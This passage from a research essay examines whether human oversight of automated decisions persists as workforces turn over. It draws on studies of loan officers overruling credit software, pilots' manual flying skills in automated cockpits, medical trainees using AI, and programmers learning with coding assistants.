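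By the time the fieldwork ended in 2025, the bank's managers had become concerned. One worried that customers who felt technology did everything would see no value in a bank with branches and personal advisers, and would move to a digital bank. He did not suggest letting the consultants make the decisions again.

### Lenders that let staff overrule the machine

Other German lenders never took the decision away from staff entirely. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and later interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders, about consumer loans of up to roughly a million euros. It describes a process in which software rates each application green, yellow or red. Front-desk staff should generally approve green applications and refuse red ones. If the software gives no clear answer, it rates the application yellow, and a risk analyst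 reviews the case and can decide largely independently. Staff can also depart from a green or red rating in special circumstances, or bypass the software altogether.

Loan staff gave examples of when they would miss this authority. One adviser had a customer who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment was easily enough to live on until then, but the software treated him as having no income. Another banker recalled a couple on parental leave who got a home loan only because an employee understood their situation and processed the application by hand. A credit risk expert acknowledged that the rating mattered but insisted that "people make the decisions".

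These people sound much more attached to human authority than the automation-trained consultants at Main Finance, but Züger and colleagues chose them for their long experience and did not compare them with recruits. Their rules also leave some decisions to them. A recruit who receives every yellow case has to make lending decisions from her first week as a risk analyst, so she gains her own reference point even though the software was there before her.

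Most interviewees described human expertise as central and superior, but some thought the software's recommendations were more objective, and the researchers judged that loan officers' understanding of their profession was "in a state of flux". Many front-line staff also mistakenly called the software AI, whereas managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Staff who overestimate a system in this way may be slower to overrule it.

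Lenders also have a legal reason to keep people involved. European data protection rules restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, and the European Court of Justice has ruled that the rules can apply even when a person takes part, if that person relies heavily on an automated score. A lender therefore can't avoid the restriction just by having someone sign. This reason holds whether or not any of its staff remember deciding loans unaided.

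Encouragement from an employer or researcher may also make staff more willing to question a machine. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

A Chinese lender handed its loan decisions to an AI system and later returned them to people. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies the company, which is in Zhejiang province and lends to small businesses. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and the AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk, and the AI refused so many applicants that the business struggled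 to grow. The company brought people back. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer reads its report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

These officers were new hires, not the ones who had decided loans before 2021. They did not defer to the AI. The researchers analysed 18,490 loans from 2024 that officers had approved, and the AI had advised refusing 60.9% of them. The officers also lent more money, and on easier terms, than it recommended.

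| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit in yuan, as calculated in 2025 | 13,377 | 13,153 |
| Profit in yuan, as calculated in 2026 | 12,109 | 13,153 |

To find out whether the officers' changes paid off, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms:

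officer's contribution = 100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent

In the 2025 version, this averaged −0.495%, so the officers slightly reduced profits overall, although they increased them on 52% of loans. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) updated the same study and put the average at +0.209%, with officers adding value on 57% of loans. The loans and the officers' decisions were the same in both versions, and the main difference is an assumption about loans that the AI would have refused. The 2025 version assumed that the company would have charged the high rates the AI had suggested for them, while the 2026 version assumed that it would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. If that assumption determines whether the average is positive or negative, the study does not clearly show whether the officers were better or worse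 than the AI overall.

The variation between loans is more informative. In the 2026 figures, officers contributed about 0.46 percentage points more when they had noted that the borrower's family would support the loan, the sort of fact the AI could easily miss. They contributed about 1 point less when they came from the borrower's home town, and 0.7 points less when they were behind their colleagues in loans approved. The company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen.

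That screen is a reason not to treat the 60.9% as a measure of how strongly officers believed in human authority. Officers could earn a larger bonus by approving more loans, which often required overruling the AI. The sample also leaves out applications the officers refused, so it cannot show how often they turned down someone the AI would have accepted.

The case shows that a company can restore human authority without the employees who used to exercise it there. The company had a commercial reason to do so, gave new people the power to decide and rewarded them for using it. But these officers may well have learned to lend elsewhere. As an example of resistance to algorithms, Chen and colleagues quote a claim to judge better than the model after "more than ten years of experience". The company was less than ten years old in 2024, so nobody could have gained that much experience there. If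 every lender had handed its decisions to AI in 2021 and left them to AI for a generation, this company would have had much more trouble finding experienced officers to hire.

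## What happened to pilots who grew up with automated cockpits?

The Chinese lender left its decisions to a machine for less than three years, whereas airlines have flown highly automated aircraft since the early 1980s. US airline pilots must retire at 65, an age that even someone who was 21 in 1982 has now reached. Hardly anyone who flew airliners before these cockpits arrived still does. If replacing staff were enough to end the human-authority norm, it should have ended in aviation by now.

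### Screens, autopilots and flight computers

In a *glass cockpit*, computer screens replace most of the round dials that showed pilots their speed, height and heading. The screens display information, while other systems fly the aircraft. Most glass cockpits have both, so researchers often use "glass" loosely to mean the screens and these systems together. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the main systems that do the flying.

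| System | What it does | What a pilot does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight director | Works out which control movements will keep the aircraft on course, and displays them | Works them out from the basic instruments |
| Autopilot | Moves the controls | Moves them by hand |
| Autothrottle | Adjusts engine power | Moves the thrust levers |
| Flight management computer | Tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point on the route | Follows a chart, tunes in radio beacons and decides when to turn |
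| Crew-alerting system | Detects many faults and recommends a response | Compares instruments to find out which is wrong |

The flight management computer comes closest to making decisions. Pilots enter the route before departure, and the computer determines when the aircraft has reached each point and where it goes next. But pilots can overrule it, unlike the loan consultants at Main Finance, who could not overrule CleverLoan. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, requires a control for disconnecting the autopilot quickly.

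"Flying by hand" can mean two things. A pilot may move the controls herself but follow the flight director's prompts, usually with the autothrottle on. Or she may switch off the flight director too and work from the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on *raw data*. She decides for herself how to steer only when flying on raw data, though the computer may still supply the route.

### What experienced pilots forget

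Casner and colleagues started from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where they were and recognising faults. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether automation had a similar effect on pilots who flew all the time.

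Researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. All 16 had practised raw-data flying a good deal in their original training, but only two still did it at least sometimes. None still practised navigating by radio beacon.

Most of the pilots handled the aircraft reasonably well. As they approached the airport area on raw data, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Speed errors became common only when the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away. During that maneuver, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

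They did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

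Nearly all of the 16 pilots tuned in the beacon and reached it, so they still remembered how to use the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

The researchers also secretly disabled the alerting system and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong. But when an altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots did not check the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

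About every two minutes during the session, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following along while the computer navigated. One session cannot establish that, because poor navigators might daydream more.

Later writers have sometimes overstated what the experiment found. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot in a single day, but Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, says the experiment found a decline of about 30% over four months without practice, a figure Casner and colleagues did not report.

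All 16 pilots had first learned to fly by hand, so the experiment is evidence of deskilling but did not test never-skilling. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about handling may not hold for future pilots if flight schools emphasize these skills less.

### Recent practice and the year a pilot trained

Other experiments compared pilots with different amounts of practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an approach to a runway by hand on raw data. The pilots were captains and first officers (co-pilots) from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the approach path less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school.

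Time since flight school is the closest measure in these experiments of when pilots entered the profession. If when they trained mattered most, it should have predicted their accuracy better than how much they had flown recently. However, the older and newer pilots had probably all learned to fly by hand, so the experiments did not compare hand-trained pilots with automation-trained ones.

Ebbatson (2009) reached a similar result in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, which he and his colleagues published as a paper in 2010. An examiner rated a significant proportion of airline pilots as poor on a difficult hand-flying task. Their performance depended on how much they had flown by hand recently rather than over their careers, and this particularly affected how well they held their airspeed. Casner and colleagues describe the weakness that Ebbatson's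 team found as "rustiness" and say that few of the errors were serious enough to matter on a real flight.

Experience with glass cockpits did not clearly make pilots worse at flying with dials. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow had an instructor rate 110 professional pilots during an hour in a simulator with round dials (*Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight Skills*, 2006). The pilots were preparing for job interviews at a major airline, which gave them good reason to practise beforehand. About two-thirds had at least 100 hours in glass cockpits. Pilots with more glass-cockpit hours knew instrument procedures better, and the researchers found no significant link between those hours and poor handling.

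Pilots who more often flew approaches by hand handled the controls more smoothly, but the correlation was only 0.24, so how often they flew by hand accounts for about 6% of the variation in smoothness. Young and colleagues write in their abstract that pilots who are more likely to use automation scan their instruments less effectively, but their results do not show this.

Pilots can also notice that their skills have declined without realising by how much. In AeroSafety World's *Diminishing Skills* (2010), the airline captain Michael Gillen reports on 30 US airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data. A score of 4 out of 5 matched the standard for an airline pilot's licence. The pilots averaged 3.2 for take-offs and 2.4 for holding patterns, in which an aircraft circles while it waits to land. Nearly 80% agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined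 over time. Yet all 30 agreed, about half of them strongly, that they could fly a sequence of these manoeuvres on raw data.

These pilots noticed more than the Finnish accountants did, perhaps because airlines regularly test pilots in simulators, while nobody tested the accountants. The pilots used their own earlier skill as a reference point, though this led them to overestimate their present skill.

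Gillen found no difference between pilots of wide-body aircraft, who make few landings, and pilots of narrow-body aircraft, who make many. This seems to conflict with Haslbeck and Hoermann's result. But Gillen's wide-body pilots had more experience with older aircraft, which may have made up for their lack of recent practice. A sample of 30 is also small enough that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

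### Pilots who learned on screens

Few researchers have studied pilots who first learned to fly in glass cockpits, which have screens instead of dials. *Transitioning from Digital to Analog Instrumentation* (Whitehurst and Rantz, 2011) found no experiments on pilots moving from screens to dials. It cites a survey of flight instructors at one college, who reported that 95% of students trained on screens had trouble keeping track of their situation when they first used dials. Most got over it, but 7% were still struggling at the end of that phase of training. The 5% who had no trouble had all flown with dials before.

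Whitehurst and Rantz then ran a trial with six students who had trained on screens. All six flew a simulated aircraft with a glass cockpit. Three then switched to a version with dials and performed worse than the three who stayed with the glass cockpit. They treated the 24 later flights as independent in their analysis, although each student flew four of them, so the statistics overstate the strength of the result.

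Swinburne's *Melbourne research into pilot behaviour leading to safer skies* (2014) adds a little support. In it, David Newman, who ran the university's flight simulation laboratory, says that pilots trained on dials adapt easily to screens, but that switching from screens to dials is much harder.

The reference point these students lacked was familiarity with dial instruments. A student who can't read a dial quickly still knows that she is flying the aircraft. People who know the old instruments don't necessarily want them back, either. CAA New Zealand (2015) quotes John Parker, an examiner with 9,000 flying hours who trained on dials and is a complete fan of the glass cockpit.

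For a long time, airlines had hardly any recruits who had trained only in cockpits with screens instead of dials. In *The Impact of Transition Training on Adapting to Technically Advanced Aircraft*, Di Renzo and Bliss surveyed 48 pilots in training at a US regional airline in 2008. They had planned to compare pilots trained on dials, on screens and on both, but dropped the screens-only group because it had just one pilot. The pilots split almost evenly on whether advanced technology weakens basic flying skills. All four instructors surveyed thought it made those skills harder to maintain.

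More data exist on a newer route into the job. *The Multi Crew Pilot Licence*, by Wikander and Dahlström, describes how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, introduced the licence in 2006 as an alternative to traditional training. The course prepares trainees from the start to be airline co-pilots, and assesses their competence instead of relying on accumulated flying hours. Critics feared that it would produce weaker pilots. According to FlightGlobal, the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, approved of how the course monitors trainees' skills but objected that nobody had shown that graduates could be assessed as potential captains.

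So far, the graduates have done well. Rosenkrans (2014) reports that captains at participating airlines generally accepted them and sometimes preferred them to traditionally trained first officers. *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL* (Balkan, Soran and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 months of flight data from 123 graduates and 251 traditionally trained first officers at one airline. The graduates had significantly fewer hard landings and fewer landings too far down the runway. However, the airline did not assign people to the two routes at random, so it may have picked stronger candidates for one of them. Good landings are also weak evidence of the skills that Casner's pilots had lost, such as working out their position without a computer.

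Todd and Thomas (2013) examined check flights at three airlines in *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment*, a report for Australia's air safety investigator. They compared cadets, whom an airline trains from scratch, with pilots who had first flown elsewhere. All the pilots met the required standard. At all three airlines, fewer of the inexperienced pilots exceeded it in leadership and situation awareness, but at one airline this gap had narrowed among cadets after five years.

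This evidence does not show that a generation of pilots failed to learn their job. But cadets and multi-crew trainees also first learn to fly a small aircraft by hand, so they are not strictly automation-trained. No study here follows airline pilots who never learned to fly by hand, because the industry does not license them.

### How airlines came to discourage hand-flying

Airlines had sound reasons to prefer automation, which holds a course more precisely, saves fuel and leaves pilots free to watch for problems. According to Young and colleagues, confidence in its safety and efficiency led many airlines to require pilots to use it as fully as possible. Regulators also require the autopilot in some airspace, where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet above one another. Pilots handed over much of their work mainly because of company policies and official rules rather than generational turnover.

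In January 2013 the FAA warned airlines in *Manual Flight Operations*, a one-page safety alert, that an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and, when the workload was low, on ordinary flights. It also wanted pilots to know when they should use the automation. Airlines were not required to follow this advice.

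Later that year the FAA adopted a binding rule on simulator training. Pilots would have to practise flying arrivals and departures by hand, recovering from stalls and coping with false airspeed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

The US transport department's internal watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General, then checked whether the advice had made any difference. For *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), it visited nine randomly chosen airlines, only two of which had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had analysed industry-wide data to confirm this. The FAA could not tell whether pilots were flying by hand more often than before its alert.

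Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which sounds like the FAA's advice, but its managers admitted that their pilots rarely or never flew in them. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf said most switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to avoid mistakes that would count against them.

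In 2017, the FAA again urged airlines to adopt policies that encouraged hand-flying and to let crews judge when it was safe (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). The FAA has also cited Casner and colleagues' experiment as evidence that skills such as navigation fade quickly without practice. Further guidance followed in 2022.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious than the FAA about hand-flying. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA notes that the FAA's 2022 guidance suggests pilots could do a lot of hand-flying on normal flights, but it wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. It also found that European airlines' policies still varied widely. Some required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

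Ebbatson describes an accident that helps explain this caution. The crew of an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in Britain chose to fly the approach by hand because the weather was fairly good. They forgot to select a setting on the flight computer, ended up too high and could not stabilise the aircraft. It landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators judged the pilot's manual flying skill inadequate. More practice might have prevented the accident, but leaving the autopilot on would have prevented it too.

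The latest survey suggests that practice still lags behind the advice. In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), the training specialist Sunjoo Advani reports answers from senior training staff and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Thirty per cent admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. Some said that many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying with passengers on board, and that pilots avoid it for fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations. Leaving aside requirements for recent landings, Leonidov found no current rule requiring regular hand-flying between yearly checks.

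### Asiana Flight 214

A 2013 crash in San Francisco shows how a crew can lose track of what the automation is doing. On 6 July, six months after the FAA's first alert, a Boeing 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana hit a seawall just short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

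The weather was clear and almost windless when Asiana 214 came in to land. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777 and had to land by sight, without the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down. He later told investigators he had been "very concerned" about this, AirlineRatings reports in *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

The 777 was too high at first. The Los Angeles Times article *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) explains that as the pilots corrected this, they unintentionally stopped the autothrottle from controlling their speed. The plane became too slow and sank too low. By the time the crew tried to abandon the landing, they were less than 100 feet up and could not climb fast enough.

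In Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*, the NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt says the pilot thought the aircraft would do something it was not designed to do. This is almost the reverse of an unnoticed delegation, because the pilots didn't realise they had to take over a task the machine had been doing.

Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet above the ground. *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation on the crash, describes the pilot flying as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. Investigators also blamed the instructor beside him for not stepping in soon enough.

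That instructor should have had a good reference point. He was 49, had 12,307 flying hours and had flown for the South Korean air force before joining Asiana in 1996, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. But he had qualified as an instructor less than a month before the crash, which may have mattered more than how he had learned to fly. As at the Finnish accounting firm, experience did not ensure that the veteran noticed the problem in time.

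The NTSB recommended that Asiana change its policy to let pilots fly by hand more, both in training and on ordinary flights. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that automation had made flying safer but that "the human must be the boss" (AIN, 2014). Investigators also thought that the complexity of the 777's automation had contributed to the crash, but Boeing disputed this.

### Who raised the alarm?

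Pilots had worried for years about losing their manual skills. Gillen cites a 1998 Australian survey in which 43% of pilots said these skills had declined since they began flying advanced aircraft. After an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, killing 264 people, the FAA set up a team to study how crews work with automation. In 1996 the team reported that pilots often misunderstood what the automation was doing.

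Regulators acted mainly on accident and flight data. Flight recorders preserve what a crew did whether or not the person reading the data has ever flown without an autopilot, so organisations can discover a problem that individual workers have stopped noticing.

The investigators' own memory of flying by hand may still have helped them interpret the records. Casner holds an airline pilot's licence, another member of his team flies 747s, and Gillen is an airline captain. Nobody knows whether investigators who had never flown an aircraft by hand would have recognised a handling error as readily, or concluded that pilots needed more practice rather than more automation.

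### The dispute over flying with fewer pilots

Some manufacturers and airlines want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, so that long flights need fewer pilots. Pilots' unions oppose this, arguing that a second pilot catches mistakes and can take over if the first falls ill. Research for EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots on duty.

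Union members have jobs to protect as well as a view about safety, much as the German loan consultants had status to protect. Still, most airline pilots today started work long after the autopilot arrived, and they defend the human role in the cockpit as firmly as loan consultants who had once set loan terms themselves defended theirs. Both sides in the dispute still expect at least one person to be in command.

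### Is aviation a counterexample?

Nearly the whole pilot workforce has changed since highly automated airliners arrived, yet regulators now ask for more hand-flying than many airlines allowed 20 years ago. Newcomers did not need to remember the older cockpits to accept that a pilot should be able to take control. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that turnover alone must weaken that norm.

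Few pilots have ever joined an airline trained only on automation, because flight schools teach every cohort to fly by hand before airlines teach them to manage a computer. A new first officer can therefore compare the automation with her own experience of flying, even if that experience comes from a small training aircraft. Aviation shows that an industry can survive complete turnover if it keeps giving recruits this experience. Because aviation has never stopped doing so, medical trainees who learn alongside AI may provide a closer test of what would happen if an industry did.

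The norm that survived is also narrower than the one before automation. Pilots are still expected to be able to overrule the machine, but they are largely no longer expected to make the routine decisions. Regulators want them to practise enough to overrule it well. They do not want pilots to steer by hand for ten hours across the Pacific, and few pilots would want to.

Aviation had unusual help in keeping the second expectation because crashes are public, independent investigators explain them, and pilots share the danger with their passengers. A bank that wrongly refuses a customer a loan may never find out, and the loan officer is in no physical danger.

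Even with these advantages, the norm may be weaker in the cockpit than in the regulators' guidance. One comment in Advani's survey was that less experienced pilots practise hand-flying less than their seniors do. This was only an impression, and new pilots may be more cautious until they gain confidence. But if it is right and they don't catch up later, future captains will have done less hand-flying than the captains they replace, and their first officers will have fewer chances to see anyone do it.

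## Are today's trainees failing to learn the decisions that AI now makes?

Student pilots fly by hand before an airline teaches them to manage a flight computer, but student doctors aren't guaranteed similar practice without AI. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees said they already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing and research, while 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI. Medical schools' policies range from banning AI to welcoming it. New programmers can also ask an AI assistant for code before they have written any themselves.

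These trainees could become the first automation-trained cohorts in their professions. To support the claim about turnover, researchers would have to show both that trainees fail to learn the decisions AI makes for them and that they don't realise it.

### How a doctor might never learn to diagnose

When a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain, the doctor first has to think of possible causes. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 42 million such visits in the United States. Only 5.1% of them ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and in more than half the cause was unrelated to the heart, so a doctor has to keep several possibilities in mind. If AI writes the first list every time, a trainee gets practice in comparing causes but not in thinking of them.

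*AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (Ke et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) proposes three ways AI could keep medical students from learning to make decisions themselves. Cottingham (2026) summarises them in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*. Students may never develop clinical reasoning because AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust the AI and when to check it. They may also become worse at monitoring their own thinking, so that they don't recognise when they are unsure.

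Poor self-monitoring matters most for the claim about turnover. Students who don't realize that they can't diagnose chest pain unaided have no reason to ask for help or to insist that a senior doctor look at the case.

Ke and colleagues describe a risk but do not demonstrate an effect in trainees. Tsim and colleagues list the current empirical support for never-skilling as "none". Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that researchers had not yet done the matched comparisons that would settle the question. Much of the concern comes from older colleagues. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about computers that read heart traces, one clinician mentioned worries that juniors "born into that system" would lose certain skills.

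### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of lost skill in medicine comes from four clinics in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI program that detects possible growths during the procedure, and doctors used it in some procedures but not others. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the program arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

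This study cannot show never-skilling, because its 19 doctors had learned to find adenomas long before the program existed. At most, they lost a skill they already had. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

The Polish doctors may not have lost a skill, since three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years. Budzyń and a co-author told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when they used such a program. The doctors may have fallen into the same habit and kept it when the program was off, which would be closer to automation complacency than to deskilling.

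The study also compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so something else may have changed between them. The average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The patients also differed, but one difference makes the result more convincing, because more of the later patients were men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate.

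*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on how doctors perform unaided after working with AI. A Norwegian trial has since come closer to testing trainees. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had performed more. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger.

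| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors did about as well after losing the AI as they had before getting it, so they had neither learned from it nor lost skill.

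The result is less reassuring for trainees than it looks. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first period and the last, and they might have improved more without AI, but the study had no comparison group that worked without it throughout. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. The estimate is imprecise, and the group's true detection rate afterwards could have been anywhere from roughly 27% to 39%.

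Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Any loss may therefore be temporary. But the doctors in the Norwegian trial, like airline cadets, had started without automation. Each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before using the program.

### What students do with AI beside them

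Most trials that involve beginners test them while they can still use the AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students who could consult a language model diagnosed more accurately than students who could not. They also did better than the model alone, so they must have contributed something themselves. The trial doesn't show how well they would diagnose the next patient without the model.

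Students may also learn the wrong thing. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Teng and colleagues as evidence of this mis-skilling. Medical students who read misleading AI-written explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who had no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Someone who has learned a wrong rule this way does have a reference point, but she would be judging the AI by a rule she got from it.

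### Learning to program with an assistant

Software offers a cleaner test, because researchers can choose something participants have never done. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once and that none of them knew. A random half had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks if asked. The researchers gave everyone up to 35 minutes and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library.

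People with the AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked alone (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

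The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
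| Began with questions but gradually handed over the coding | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who kept asking the assistant for explanations scored about as well as people without AI, or better. Those who used it to fix their errors took the longest and learned the least, so spending more time did not ensure that people learned more.

Only about 26 people had the assistant, so each row describes a handful of them. They also chose their own approach. Someone who already half understood the ideas may have found it easier to ask good questions, so the questions may not have caused the higher score. And although these programmers were new to Trio, more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they could compare the assistant's work with a lot of code they had written themselves. Shen and Tamkin showed that AI can keep people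 from learning one new tool in an afternoon, but not whether it would have the same effect over a whole career.

### When the AI goes away

Similar experiments with students have had mixed results. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which unrestricted AI access improved high-school students' practice work but lowered their exam scores once they lost it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that a tutor that gave only hints and left the reasoning to the student largely avoided this harm. That doesn't always work, because students may not put up with the hints. In a small study, most people whose chatbot answered questions with more questions stopped engaging with it, and they did worse on an immediate test than people whose chatbot gave direct answers.

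*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several experiments that tested how people performed without AI after using it. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, people who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse when they later worked alone. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage once they had to work without it.

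Wu and colleagues found the same division in a logic-puzzle experiment that tested people without AI before and after a period when they could ask it for help. People learned less when the help had replaced their own reasoning. Across these studies, how people used AI seems to have mattered more than whether they used it, though in most of them people chose how to use it. If that holds at work, two recruits trained at the same time on the same software could end up with very different knowledge of the decision it makes.

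### Can a trainee tell what is missing?

A trainee may know that she can't do something without AI. She lacks the skill but still has a kind of reference point, because she knows there is a decision to learn. The claim about turnover depends on trainees not knowing what they lack, so studies of confidence are more relevant than test scores.

Trainees were already poor judges of their own ability before chatbots existed. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 157 first-year medical students examined simulated patients, and between 95% and 98% overestimated how well they had done. Feedback does not reliably correct this overconfidence on complex cases. To blame AI for trainees' overconfidence today, researchers therefore have to show that AI increased it.

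There are signs that relying on AI can leave people overconfident. Tsim and colleagues cite work in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but no less confident. Wu and colleagues' participants overestimated how well they would later do alone. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and then reconsidered. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, and their confidence rose much more often than it fell. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the same image a second time, which the study could not rule out because it had no group that did so without AI.

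People who check an AI's work can also misjudge how well they have checked it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw AI coding agents. The participants ran tests, inspected the results and believed they had checked the work, but they often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found many more of the defects on some tasks than on others.

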